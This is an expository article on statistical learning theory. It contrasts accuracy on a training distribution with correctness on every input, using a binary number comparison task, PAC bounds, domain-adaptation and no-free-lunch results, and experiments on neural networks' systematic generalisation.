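# Accuracy on a Distribution and Correctness on Every Input

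## What does it mean for a learned function to be accurate, and what would make it correct?

Machine learning builds functions from examples. An engineer collects inputs with their right answers and runs an algorithm that searches for a function to fit them, rather than writing the rule by hand. Statistical learning theory and computational learning theory are the mathematical study of when this works. Their central results concern accuracy, which is how often the learned function gives the right answer on inputs like those in the collection. Programmers and mathematicians often want correctness, which is a stronger property. A correct addition routine gives the right sum for every pair of numbers, so one wrong sum is enough to show that a routine is incorrect.

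### Comparing two binary numbers

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) uses a comparison problem to study what a model can and cannot learn from random examples. The input is a single string made of two binary numbers of the same length, side by side, and the task is to decide whether the left number is at least as large as the right. The numbers can be any length. Two eight-bit numbers, for example, make a string of 16 bits.

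The domain, X, is the set of all inputs for which the question makes sense, here the 2^16 = 65,536 strings of 16 bits. The target function, f, gives the right answer for each input x, so f(x) is 1 if the left number is at least as large as the right and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm receives a training sample, which is a list of inputs paired with their values under f, but not the rule that defines f. It outputs a learned function, h, that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string in the domain, including those not in the sample.

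The inputs in the sample come from an input distribution, D, which assigns a probability to each string. The theory assumes that each input is drawn from D independently of the others, so the same string can appear twice. The inputs that D can produce form its support. (For continuous inputs, the support is the smallest closed set that has probability one.) If D gives every string the same probability, its support is the whole domain. If D can produce exactly the pairs in which both numbers are below 16, its support has 256 strings, and the other 65,280 lie outside it. In the textbook setting of *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), the learning algorithm's only information about D and f comes from the sample.

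### Counting mistakes

Suppose the algorithm outputs a shortcut, a function h that compares only the first four bits of each number. If those bits differ, they determine which number is larger, so h is right. h outputs 1 whenever they are equal, which is wrong if the left number's last four bits are smaller than the right's. The first four bits can match in 16 ways, and the left number's last four bits can be smaller in 120 ways, so h is wrong on 16 × 120 = 1,920 of the 65,536 strings.

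A loss is a number that scores a single answer. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The training error of h is its average loss over the training sample. Its expected loss is its average loss over inputs drawn from a stated distribution, which for zero-one loss is the probability of a mistake on a fresh draw. If all strings are equally likely, the shortcut has an expected loss of 1,920/65,536, or about 2.9%. The worst-case loss is the largest loss on any single input in the domain. For the shortcut it is 1, and it would still be 1 if the shortcut were wrong on one string instead of 1,920.

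The algorithm can compute only the training error, and a low training error can be misleading. A sample of 20 uniform draws has a better than even chance of missing all 1,920 bad strings, in which case the shortcut has zero training error. For a function fixed before the sample is drawn, György and colleagues put the gap between training error and expected loss at the order of 1/√n for n examples. But a learning algorithm chooses its function after seeing the sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the extreme case of a predictor that stores the answers in the sample and outputs 0 for everything else. Its training error is zero, but in their example, where inputs vary continuously, its expected loss is one half, the same as random guessing. On the comparison task, a table of this kind built from 1,000 uniform draws would still err on about 49% of newly drawn inputs.

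### The two claims

A claim of accuracy has this form:

Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

A claim of correctness has this one:

For every x in X, h(x) = f(x).

The accuracy claim depends on a distribution D and a tolerance ε (epsilon), so changing D can make the claim false even if h and f stay the same. The correctness claim depends on neither. It is a universal claim, meaning that a property holds for every input in a stated domain, however rarely that input occurs. Correctness in this sense means a worst-case zero-one loss of zero, which implies accuracy for every D and every ε. Accuracy for one D and ε does not imply correctness, since the shortcut is 97% accurate but still wrong on some inputs.

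### The PAC guarantee

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave learning theory its standard form of accuracy guarantee. The name came later: Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, traces "pac-learning", for "probably approximately correct", to a 1988 paper by Angluin and Laird. The modern version, as Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, defines it, starts from a class C of possible target functions that the algorithm's designer knows in advance. Leaving aside its limits on running time, the guarantee has the following structure, and the order of the clauses matters:

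- There exist a learning algorithm and a sample-size function m(ε, δ) such that,
- for every target function f in C, every distribution D over the domain, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1,
- if the algorithm receives at least m(ε, δ) independent draws from D, each with f's answer,
- then with probability at least 1 − δ over those draws,
- it outputs a function h with Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from the same D.

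The algorithm and the sample size are fixed before the target and the distribution D, so they have to work for every target in the class and every distribution. The function h is chosen last and depends on the sample, and therefore on D.

The "probably" refers to δ (delta), the chance that the draw produces an unrepresentative sample, such as a thousand pairs in which the left number happens to be larger every time. The "approximately" refers to ε, the share of fresh inputs on which h may err even after a good draw. The guarantee does not require h to be right for every x. Servedio explains that the definition cannot simply set ε to zero because learning an exactly right function may require seeing every possible input, to rule out rare "corner cases".

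Valiant's original definition of learning included a guarantee that held on every input. Whenever the learned program said yes, the correct answer had to be yes. The program could miss some yeses, and only these counted toward the error limit ε, weighted by how often such cases occur in nature. This was possible because of the functions he studied, such as conjunctions (rules of the form "this bit is 1 and that bit is 0 and so on"). To learn a conjunction, an algorithm can start with every possible condition and remove those that some positive example violates. No positive example violates a condition in the true rule, so the learned rule is at least as strict as the true one on every input. This guarantee depends on the assumption that the target is a conjunction. Valiant noted that in other circumstances it may be preferable to allow both kinds of error, weighted by a distribution, as the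 modern definition always does.

### What "distribution-free" leaves fixed

Learning theorists call the guarantee distribution-free, which, as Sterkenburg explains, means that the required sample size does not depend on D. The training inputs and the inputs that count towards the error must still come from the same D, so the guarantee does not cover h's error on a different distribution. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. The guarantee would apply in the rain forest only if the animal had learned there.

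In terms of quantifiers, the theory supplies this: for every D, a sample from D will probably yield an h with small expected loss under D. A reader who takes "distribution-free" at face value may hear this instead: a sample from D will probably yield an h with small expected loss under every distribution. Those are wildly different statements. The shortcut on the comparison task is one fixed function, and its expected loss can be nearly anything:

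| How the pairs of numbers arise | Expected loss of the shortcut |
|---|---|
| All 65,536 pairs equally likely | 2.9% |
| Only pairs whose first four bits differ, equally likely | 0% |
| Only pairs whose first four bits agree, equally likely | 46.9% |
| Always 16 on the left and 17 on the right | 100% |

Valiant wanted this restriction. In his closing remarks he asked only that teacher and learner agree on an overwhelming fraction of natural inputs, and wrote that their "behavior on unnatural inputs is irrelevant". He concluded that thought experiments about unnatural hypothetical situations may be meaningless. This position is coherent for a theory of how people and animals learn concepts such as "elephant". It fits arithmetic less well, because comparing two numbers has a right answer even if nobody has ever compared them.

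### How many examples accuracy takes

For a finite class of candidate functions the sample size follows from a short argument. Let H be the set of functions that the algorithm may output, and suppose that the target is among them and that the algorithm always outputs some member of H that fits the whole sample. Call a function bad if its expected loss exceeds ε. A bad function gives the right answer on one random draw with probability below 1 − ε, and on n independent draws with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad functions. The chance that even one of them survives the sample is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εn). Requiring this to be no more than δ, and solving for n, gives

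n ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Servedio states the same bound for any finite class and any D.

For example, let H contain 2^50 functions, as many as there are programs of exactly 50 bits, and let ε = δ = 0.01. Then ln|H| is about 34.66 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.61, and their sum times 100 is just over 3,926, so 3,927 examples suffice to pick, from about a quadrillion candidates, one that is at least 99% accurate, with at least 99% confidence. Lowering δ to one in a million, for much higher confidence, raises the requirement only to 4,848. Higher accuracy can require far more examples, because the bound is proportional to 1/ε and grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

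The number of examples the formula requires does not depend on the size of the domain, which is a major strength of the theory. If the numbers to compare have 64 bits instead of eight, the domain grows to 2^128 strings, roughly 3.4 × 10^38, and 3,927 examples are still enough, provided the candidates still number 2^50 and include the comparison rule. But a function that is 99% accurate under the uniform distribution is now wrong on about 3.4 × 10^36 inputs.

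The argument extends to infinite classes, with the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) replacing ln|H|. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If no function in the class matches the target, the guarantee is instead that the expected loss of h exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most ε. A modern neural network with a million 32-bit parameters can express up to 2^32,000,000 functions, for which the bound requires about 2.2 billion examples, yet engineers routinely get accurate networks of that size from far fewer. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the theory seems ill-equipped to explain this. The puzzle concerns only the networks' accuracy on fresh draws from the training distribution.

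### Correctness as the worst distribution

Worst-case loss and expected loss look like different kinds of quantity, since only one of them involves probabilities. György and colleagues connect them with an identity. Hold the right answers fixed, let the input distribution vary freely, and the largest expected loss that any distribution can produce is exactly the worst-case loss:

sup over all D of (expected loss of h under D) = sup over all x of (loss of h at x).

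(Here "sup" means the supremum, which on a finite domain is the maximum.) The proof has two steps. First, an average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss under any distribution. Second, a distribution may put all its probability on a single input, and then the expected loss equals the loss at that input. The last row of the table is such a distribution. Its only input is the pair 16 and 17, on which the shortcut fails, so the shortcut fails every time.

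The answers must stay fixed, and only how often each input comes up can vary. If the question itself could change, say from "at least as large" to "smaller", every function would fail under some change and the identity would be useless. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training inputs and that of the inputs a system receives later. Correctness on every input is the extreme case of good performance under such shifts, with zero expected loss under all of them. György and colleagues care about this extreme because the developer of a general-purpose system does not know the distribution of its future inputs, and success on a few chosen distributions does not guarantee success on the next one.

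The disagreement region of two functions is the set of inputs on which they give different answers. For the shortcut and the true comparison rule, this region consists of those 1,920 strings, and the shortcut's expected loss under any distribution is the probability that the distribution assigns to them. A PAC guarantee bounds that probability under the training distribution but does not identify which strings are in the region.

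## Why does low average error not constrain the answers on inputs the distribution never produces?

An input with probability zero under D can be in the disagreement region without adding to the expected loss. Suppose D produces exactly the 256 pairs in which both numbers are below 16, all equally likely. The first four bits of every such number are zeros, so a function that compares only the last four bits is right every time, and its expected loss under D is exactly zero. For 16 and 1, the same function compares 0 with 1 and gets the answer wrong. Over the whole domain, it is wrong on 30,720 of the 65,536 strings, none of which D produces.

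### Changing answers at no cost

Let A be any set of inputs with probability zero under D. Take a function h, replace its answers on A with anything, and call the result h′.

The expected loss stays the same because a set of inputs with probability zero contributes nothing to the average. For the zero-one loss, the expected losses of h and h′ differ by at most the probability that a random input is in A, which is zero.

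Sampling does not reveal the change either. A single draw from D lands in A with probability zero, so the chance that at least one of n draws does so is at most n × 0 = 0. With probability one, then, h and h′ give identical answers on the entire sample, for any finite n. This holds whether an engineer trains on the sample or holds it back as a test set, since the inputs come from D in both cases.

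The argument also applies to targets. Suppose f and f′ are two possible target functions that differ only on A. Almost surely, the training sample is the same for both, so the algorithm returns the same function h. Wherever f and f′ differ, one is 0 and the other is 1, so h must be wrong for one of them. Neither a better algorithm nor more data from D can change this. In the example above, 65,280 strings lie outside the support, so 2^65,280 different functions match the comparison rule on every string that D can produce. All of them have zero expected loss, but only one is correct everywhere. If an algorithm returns that one, it is because of something other than the sample, such as the designer's decision to consider only functions of a certain form.

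### What continuity fixes

On a finite domain, the inputs with probability zero are exactly the ones outside the support. On a continuous domain, inputs inside the support can have probability zero too. If D is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, every number has probability zero, including 0.5. Changing h at 0.5, or at every rational number between 0 and 1, would not change the expected loss. So if h can be any function, zero expected loss under D does not determine its answer at any particular point.

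If h and f are continuous and agree with probability one, they agree at every point in the support. Suppose they differed at some point x in the support. By continuity, they would also differ throughout a small open region around x. That region has positive probability, because otherwise removing it from the support would leave a smaller closed set of probability one. So h and f would differ with positive probability, which contradicts the assumption. The argument requires an expected loss of exactly zero, since a small positive loss allows large errors in small regions.

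Continuity gives no such protection outside the support. Let the target be f(x) = x, with D still uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Let h(x) equal x for x ≤ 1 and x + 1000(x − 1)² for x > 1. Both h and its slope are continuous, and its expected loss is zero, but h(2) is 1,002. Replacing the 1000 with another constant can give h any other value at 2. If neither f nor h could change by more than L per unit of x, they would differ by at most 2Lr at distance r from the support, but L has to be assumed because the sample does not determine it.

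### Ten right answers and then 3,628,811

The next example needs no separate formula for the region beyond the data. The task is to return a whole number unchanged, D produces the numbers 1 to 10, and the learned function is

g(n) = n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)...(n − 10).

For each n from 1 to 10, one of the ten factors is zero, so the product is zero and g(n) = n. At n = 11 the product is 10 × 9 × ... × 1 = 3,628,800, so g(11) = 3,628,811. Similarly, g(12) = 39,916,812. A tester could run g on a billion draws from D without finding an error.

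Multiplying the product by a constant c leaves the first ten answers the same and changes the eleventh from 3,628,811 to 11 + 3,628,800c. Choosing c appropriately can give the eleventh answer any value, so the ten examples are compatible with every possible eleventh answer. Extending the tests to 1,000 does not help, because the product can also extend to (n − 1000).

The example depends on the inputs being whole numbers. If D were uniform over all real numbers from 1 to 10, g would fail almost everywhere. For instance, g(1.5) is about −33,650.

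If the distribution also includes 11, with all eleven numbers equally likely, g's expected zero-one loss rises from 0 to 1/11, or about 9%. If the loss is instead the size of the error, the average rises from 0 to about 329,891.

### How much can the error grow?

Low average error does carry over to a new distribution T if T stays close enough to D in a particular sense. Suppose there is a number C such that, for every set A of inputs,

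Pr_T[A] ≤ C · Pr_D[A].

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this kind of condition "concentrability" (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023, *Learning to Extrapolate*). If A is the set of inputs where h and the target disagree, its probability is h's error, so h's error under T is at most C times its error under D. If C = 50, an error of 0.1% under D becomes at most 5% under T. The same bound holds for any nonnegative loss.

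The first-four-bits shortcut, with its error of 2.9% when all pairs are equally likely, shows how good the bound is.

| New distribution | Smallest C | Bound on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pairs whose first four bits differ | 1.07 | 3.1% | 0% |
| Only pairs whose first four bits agree | 16 | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| Always 16 on the left and 17 on the right | 65,536 | none below 100% | 100% |

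The second row meets the bound exactly, so nobody can improve the factor C without assuming more. The third row shows that C can be finite but still too large for the bound to be useful.

If T gives positive probability to a set that has probability zero under D, no finite C satisfies the condition, because a positive number would have to be at most C × 0. For example, the function that compares only the last four bits has zero error when both numbers are below 16 but 46.9% error when all pairs are equally likely, so no multiple of the first error bounds the second.

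Such shifts occur in practice. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19, because its training data contained none. Their remedy is to let the classifier decline to answer. Netanyahu and colleagues warn that a system trained to reach goals inside one box-shaped region can perform arbitrarily poorly on goals from another region unless its designers build in further knowledge. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion about interventions on the inputs in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. If an intervention produces inputs outside the support of the training data, a guarantee requires strong assumptions about the function, for example that it continues in a straight line.

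### A bound that reaches past the support

The density-ratio condition compares D and T on every possible set of inputs, which is stricter than necessary if the learned function comes from a limited class. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use this to obtain a bound that can hold even if D and T have no inputs in common. In their setting an engineer has plenty of labelled examples from D but only unlabelled inputs from T, as when a spam filter built from one group's email moves to a new user. For every function h in a class H, and leaving aside a correction for finite samples,

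err_T(h) ≤ err_D(h) + div(D, T) + λ.

The first term, err_D(h), is the ordinary expected loss under D, which training tries to make small.

The second, div(D, T), measures how different the two distributions look to functions in H. Take any two functions in H, find the probability of their disagreement region under D and under T, and note the difference. The largest such difference over all pairs is div(D, T). It does not involve any right answers, so an engineer can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, provided H has finite VC dimension. (The original notation has a divergence twice this size and then halves it.)

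The last term, λ, is the joint error, the smallest value of err_D(h\*) + err_T(h\*) that any single function h\* in H achieves. If λ is large, no function in H has low error under both distributions.

The proof bounds err_T(h) by comparing h with h\*. If h is wrong on an input from T, then either h\* is also wrong there or the two disagree, so err_T(h) is at most err_T(h\*) plus the probability under T that they disagree. That probability exceeds the probability under D that they disagree by at most div(D, T). If h and h\* disagree on an input from D, at least one of them is wrong, so the probability under D that they disagree is at most err_D(h) + err_D(h\*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

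For the last-four-bits function, let D be restricted to numbers below 16 and T be uniform over all pairs. If H contains this function and the true comparison rule, λ is zero because the true rule is right everywhere. The two functions never disagree under D but disagree on 46.9% of inputs under T, so div is 46.9%. The engineer could discover this disagreement from unlabelled pairs. If H contains only the last-four-bits function, div is zero because there is no second function to disagree with it, and λ is 46.9%. The bound is the same in both cases, but in the second the unlabelled pairs can't reveal the problem.

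Computing λ requires err_T, which requires right answers on inputs from T. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues admit this, and add that with enough labelled data from T "we would not need to adapt a source classifier in the first place". In their experiments on Amazon reviews of five types of product, they treated λ as negligible. That seems reasonable for reviews, since a classifier that gives positive words positive weight should work about as well for books as for kitchenware. They found that training on product types further from apparel led to more errors on apparel reviews. The bound gave no useful numerical guarantee there, because the estimated distance for books and DVDs already exceeded one half.

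### Why no algorithm can do without both conditions

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that neither a small div alone nor a small λ alone is enough, whatever the algorithm. This holds even under covariate shift, the common assumption that the right answer to each input is the same under D and T.

The first example has a small div. It uses 2,000 points on a line, numbered from 0 to 1,999. D produces the odd-numbered points and T the even-numbered ones, all equally likely. H contains the threshold functions, which output 1 to the left of some cut and 0 to the right. Two thresholds disagree on the stretch between their cuts. Odd and even points alternate, so any stretch contains at most one more of one kind than the other. There are 1,000 points of each kind, so div is 0.001.

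Now suppose every odd point has the answer 0, and the even points either all have the answer 0 or all have the answer 1. The algorithm receives the same information in both cases, odd points labeled 0 and even points with no labels. Whatever function it returns, each even point is an error in exactly one of the cases, so the two error rates add to 1 and at least one of them is 50% or more. The theorem makes this precise for random samples. For every algorithm and all sample sizes, there is a target for which the error under T is at least one half with probability at least one half.

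Covariate shift holds in both cases because no point occurs under both distributions, so there is no point where their labels could disagree. The joint error λ is 0 in the first case and 0.999 in the second. The unlabelled inputs are identical in the two cases, so no method can estimate λ from them alone.

A small λ fails for a related reason. Let D spread its inputs evenly from 0 to 1, with the answer 1 everywhere except between 0.97 and 0.99, where it is 0. T produces inputs only between 0.99 and 1, interleaved with D's so that again no point occurs under both. T's answers may be all 1 or all 0. If they are all 1, a cut at 1 has 2% error under D and none under T. If they are all 0, a cut at 0.97 has 1% error under D and none under T. So λ is at most 2% either way, but the algorithm cannot determine which cut is right for T.

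One might try to fix this by reweighting the training sample so that examples resembling T's inputs count for more. In the last example, ordinary training picks the cut at 0.97, which has the lower error under D, so the trained model outputs 0 on every input from T. Reweighting puts more weight on D's examples in the last 1%, where the answers are all 1, so the model outputs 1 on those inputs instead. If T's answers are 1, reweighting reduces the error on T from 100% to 0%, but if they are 0, it raises the error from 0% to 100%.

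Engineers have tried to shrink the visible terms directly by training a neural network to compute features that look alike under both distributions while keeping the error on D small. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a simple counterexample in which the features look alike and the error on D is small, but the adaptation can still fail.

The disjoint supports in these constructions keep the proofs simple. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues remark that giving the missing points a very small probability would leave the phenomena in their examples unchanged. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that the number of examples required can grow without limit as the domain grows, even under very strong assumptions about how D and T relate and with a small class that contains the target. By contrast, the PAC calculation required 3,927 examples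 regardless of the size of the domain.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem covers every input outside the training sample, a larger set that includes inputs D could have produced but didn't. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gave the best-known version. For a finite domain, two possible answers and zero-one loss, it means that if the training inputs don't exhaust the domain, every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly one half on the remaining inputs, averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight.

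Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this lack of constraint with oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and the task is to predict which are tasty. Suppose the training sample covers six kinds, none of them tasty. Each of the other two may be tasty or not, which leaves four possibilities. Any prediction for these two kinds is right about both in one possibility, right about one in two, and wrong about both in one, so its average error is one half. Predicting that neither is tasty therefore does no better on average than predicting that both are.

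Wolpert concluded that low training error, a small VC dimension and a large sample do not together imply low error outside the sample. This is compatible with the PAC guarantee because the two results concern different targets. The PAC calculation assumed that the target was one of 2^50 candidates. If the target is instead a uniformly random function, the chance that any candidate fits 3,927 distinct examples is at most 2^50 × 2^−3,927, or 2^−3,877. Even if one did fit, it would do so by chance, and its answers on other inputs would be no better than coin flips.

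The obvious objection to averaging uniformly over targets is that our world does not look like a uniformly random function. The uniform average assumes that each unseen answer is a fair coin flip, no matter how much data has been seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse earlier critics who described this as a universe in which learning is impossible, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) dismisses the assumption as absurd for any real situation. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) replace the uniform average with one that favours simple targets, and prove that some algorithms then do better than others. However, the very good general-purpose algorithms they describe are computable only in the limit.

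Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses a uniform distribution over targets to show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the targets it is applied to. He denies ever advocating that distribution. Knowing that the real distribution of targets is not uniform is not enough to choose an algorithm. His favourite example is cross-validation, which chooses among algorithms by their error on held-out data. He argues that without an assumption about targets, nothing formally justifies it over "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the algorithm with the highest held-out error. He concedes that it is hard to imagine a scientist preferring anti-cross-validation.

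Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the stronger argument about averages. In the 1996 paper, Wolpert defended the uniform distribution by averaging over all possible distributions of targets, and they reply that this second average needs justification as much as the first. A weaker theorem still holds without any averaging: for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, meaning something that makes it choose one function over others that fit the data equally well. The probability-zero argument also needs no average over targets, only two targets that agree on the support and differ somewhere else.

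Sterkenburg and Grünwald then defend standard methods by arguing that many of them take two inputs, the data and a class H that the user supplies, and that learning theory justifies them relative to H. This defense works for accuracy under D, but it does not determine the answers on inputs outside the support of D, even if H contains the target. If H contains both the comparison rule and the last-four-bits function, no sample of pairs below 16 can distinguish them.

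## Is it enough if the training distribution can produce every input?

If the training distribution gives every input some positive probability, any function that differs from the target has a positive expected loss. A long enough random sample will almost surely expose the difference, but that sample may have to be impractically long.

György and colleagues begin with a simple case. The inputs are strings of d bits, all equally likely, and there are only two possible targets. One gives 0 for every string, and the other differs only in giving 1 for the string of d zeros. A learner therefore can't tell which target is correct until it sees that string. With 16 bits, a sample of 3,927 strings misses it 94% of the time. With 100 bits, even a trillion draws would include it with probability below 10^−18. To identify the target reliably, any learner needs on the order of 2^d examples, which is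 comparable to the number of possible inputs.

Low average error requires far fewer examples. Both targets are linear classifiers, rules that take a weighted sum of the bits, add a constant, and output 1 if the total is not negative. For this class, on the order of d² examples (ignoring logarithmic factors) are enough to bring the expected loss below 1/d. For d = 100, that is about 10,000 examples for an error of 1%, compared with about 10^30 for certainty about one string.

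### How rare is too rare?

György and colleagues prove a general result for any class H of possible targets. For each pair of functions in H, take the probability that they disagree on an input drawn from D, and let p be the smallest of these probabilities. With fewer than 1/(2p) examples, for every learner there is at least one target in H such that, with probability at least 1/4, the learner returns a function that differs from the target on at least one input.

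The proof extends the earlier argument about inputs with probability zero. Let h and h′ be two functions that disagree with probability exactly p. The probability that n independent draws all fall on inputs where h and h′ agree is (1 − p)^n. When that happens, the sample is the same for both targets, so the learner must fail on at least one of them. The probability of failing on h plus the probability of failing on h′ is therefore at least (1 − p)^n, and the larger of the two is at least half of that. Since (1 − p)^n is at least 1 − np, it is at least 1/2 whenever n is at most 1/(2p), so for at least one of the two targets the learner fails with probability at least 1/4.

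A failure rate of 1/4 is high, because a learner with no data could toss a coin between h and h′ and fail only half the time. The problem continues just past the threshold. For small p, the same argument gives a failure probability of at least 18% at 1/p examples, and about 0.3% at 5/p.

If H is finite, full support is enough once there are enough examples. Every wrong function in H has an expected loss of at least p, so the PAC formula for finite classes, with ε set to p, gives a sample size that rules out all of them at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by little more than a factor of ln|H|. Both bounds depend on the probability of the rarest difference between two candidates, which can be far smaller than any error rate an engineer would normally care about.

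### Two rules that differ only on ties

The first example is a bit artificial because the learner might see only zeros. The comparison task avoids this. Let the input be two m-bit numbers, so that d = 2m. The rule h≥ outputs 1 when the left number is at least as large as the right, and h> outputs 1 when the left number is strictly larger. Both are linear classifiers, and each outputs 1 on about half of all pairs.

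They disagree only when the two numbers are equal. This happens for 2^m of the 2^(2m) pairs, so p is 2^−m under the uniform distribution.

| Bits per number | Chance that a random pair is a tie | Threshold 1/(2p) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 128 examples |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 524,288 examples |
| 50 | 1 in 1.1 × 10^15 | 5.6 × 10^14 examples |

Eight-bit numbers pose no real difficulty, because a sample of 3,927 pairs contains about 15 ties on average. For 50-bit numbers, a learner that reads a million examples per second would take almost 18 years to reach the threshold.

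The number of examples needed for a low average error grows much more slowly with input length. For a linear classifier that fits all n training examples, statistical learning theory bounds the expected loss by a quantity on the order of d·log(n/δ)/n. Going from 20-bit to 50-bit numbers multiplies d by 2.5, so the number of examples needed for a given average accuracy grows by roughly the same factor, while the threshold for telling the two rules apart grows by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion.

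Any programmer checking a comparison routine would test a tie, such as 7 against 7. Ties are rare here because D is uniform. If D produced a tie half the time, a handful of examples would separate the two rules. But this fix requires the designer to know where the candidates differ. If H contains the target and every function that differs from it on exactly one input, no distribution improves on the uniform one. Some input always has a probability of at most 2^−d, so p can be no larger than that.

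### Learners that treat both rules alike

The theorem guarantees that each learner fails on some function in H, but that function may not be the one target someone cares about. For example, a program that ignores its data and always returns h≥ is exactly right whenever h≥ is the target.

György and colleagues close the loophole for symmetric learners. A learner is symmetric under a transformation if transforming the training data transforms the learned function in the same way. With label symmetry, swapping 0 and 1 in the training answers flips every prediction. With variable symmetry, reordering the input bits in the training data produces the same function with its input bits reordered. For learners that use random numbers, the requirement applies to the probabilities of the possible outputs.

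If we swap the two numbers in every pair of a sample that follows h≥ and flip every answer, the new sample follows h>. For example, the pair (5, 3) with answer 1 becomes (3, 5) with answer 0, and the tie (4, 4) with answer 1 becomes (4, 4) with answer 0. The swap also leaves the uniform distribution unchanged, so a learner with both symmetries is as likely to fail on h≥ as on h>. By the previous theorem, at least one of the two failure probabilities is at least 1/4 when there are fewer than 2^(m−1) examples. Since they are equal, both are.

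This covers many neural networks. In a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, the random starting weights are drawn the same way for every input position. If the starting weights of the last layer are also symmetric around zero, gradient training has both symmetries. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, distinguish between positions, but at the start of training they treat the symbols 0 and 1 alike. Swapping the 0s and 1s in the input and flipping the answers also turns h≥ into h>, so the same bound holds. If either kind of network is trained from scratch on fewer than 524,288 random pairs of 20-bit numbers, there is therefore at least a one-in-four chance that it gets some pair wrong, however large the network is.

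The theorem extends to other targets by comparing a target with its own transformed versions, leaving out transformations that do not change it. For example, reordering the bits does not change a rule that only counts the 1s. György and colleagues see the result as a precise form of an argument by Fodor and Pylyshyn, who claimed in 1988 that general-purpose neural networks would fail to generalise systematically. Their version applies to any symmetric learner, neural or not, and does not rule out specialised networks. It also does not directly apply to a language model that has already trained on human text, because such a model no longer treats 0 and 1 as interchangeable.

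### Training can move away from the right rule

Engineers rarely train on the zero-one loss, because it changes in jumps, leaving no slope for gradient descent to follow. They usually minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. This loss stays positive even when every answer is right, and it keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in those answers.

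Lowering a model's cross-entropy on a sample can make it wrong on inputs outside the sample. Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 0 to 10, let the right answer be 1 from 3 upwards and 0 below that, and let the sample contain only 0 and 10. The model has a cut c and assigns the answer 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−(x − c))). With c = 2.5 it is right on all eleven inputs, and its total cross-entropy on the sample is 0.079. Moving the cut to 5 lowers the cross-entropy to 0.013, because the probability of the right answer rises for 0 and stays high for 10, but the model is now wrong on 3 and 4. The zero-one loss on the sample is zero for both cuts, so minimizing it gives no reason to move the cut.

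This happens with linear classifiers in general. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that if some linear rule fits all the training examples, gradient descent on this kind of loss converges to the maximum-margin classifier, the rule whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. György and colleagues tested how many examples it takes for the maximum-margin classifier to equal h≥. The number grew exponentially with m, even when they drew examples only from the inputs nearest to the true boundary, which should be the most informative.

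In the four-bit case, the nearest inputs are the 16 ties and the 15 pairs in which the left number is smaller by one. Only one of these 31 pairs, 0111 against 1000, has different leading bits. If the sample lacks that pair, nothing in it makes the classifier put the proper weight on the leading bits, which matter most. For 20-bit numbers, the corresponding pair is one of about two million nearest inputs.

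A good sample does not fully solve the problem either. Every linear rule on d bits has a set of at most 2d + 2 examples from which the maximum-margin classifier recovers the rule exactly. György and colleagues used a small set of this kind to train a linear classifier on h≥, simulating gradient descent with infinitely small steps so that step size would not matter. Training still approached the exact rule so slowly that they had to plot time on an exponential scale. Larger steps may speed this up, but György and colleagues leave open whether that would work for language models.

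### Losing an exact solution

Experiments on logical reasoning suggest that similar problems affect larger networks. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used short puzzles in which the task is to decide whether a query follows from a set of facts and if-then rules. They worked out by hand a set of weights with which BERT, an early transformer language model, solves every puzzle in the domain, so the network can represent the right function.

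They then trained BERT on random puzzles from two generators, each of which can produce every puzzle in the domain. One picks the facts and rules first and computes the answers from them, while the other picks the answers first and then finds facts and rules to match. After training on the first generator, BERT was right on 95.5% of new six-step puzzles from that generator but only 57.3% of those from the second. After training on the second, it was right on 99.9% of that generator's two-step puzzles but only 53.0% of the first generator's. Training on a generator that could produce every puzzle was therefore not enough to make BERT accurate on the other generator's puzzles. Van den Broeck (2024), in *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models*, puts the number of possible puzzles at about 10^360, while each generator supplied 560,000 for training and testing together.

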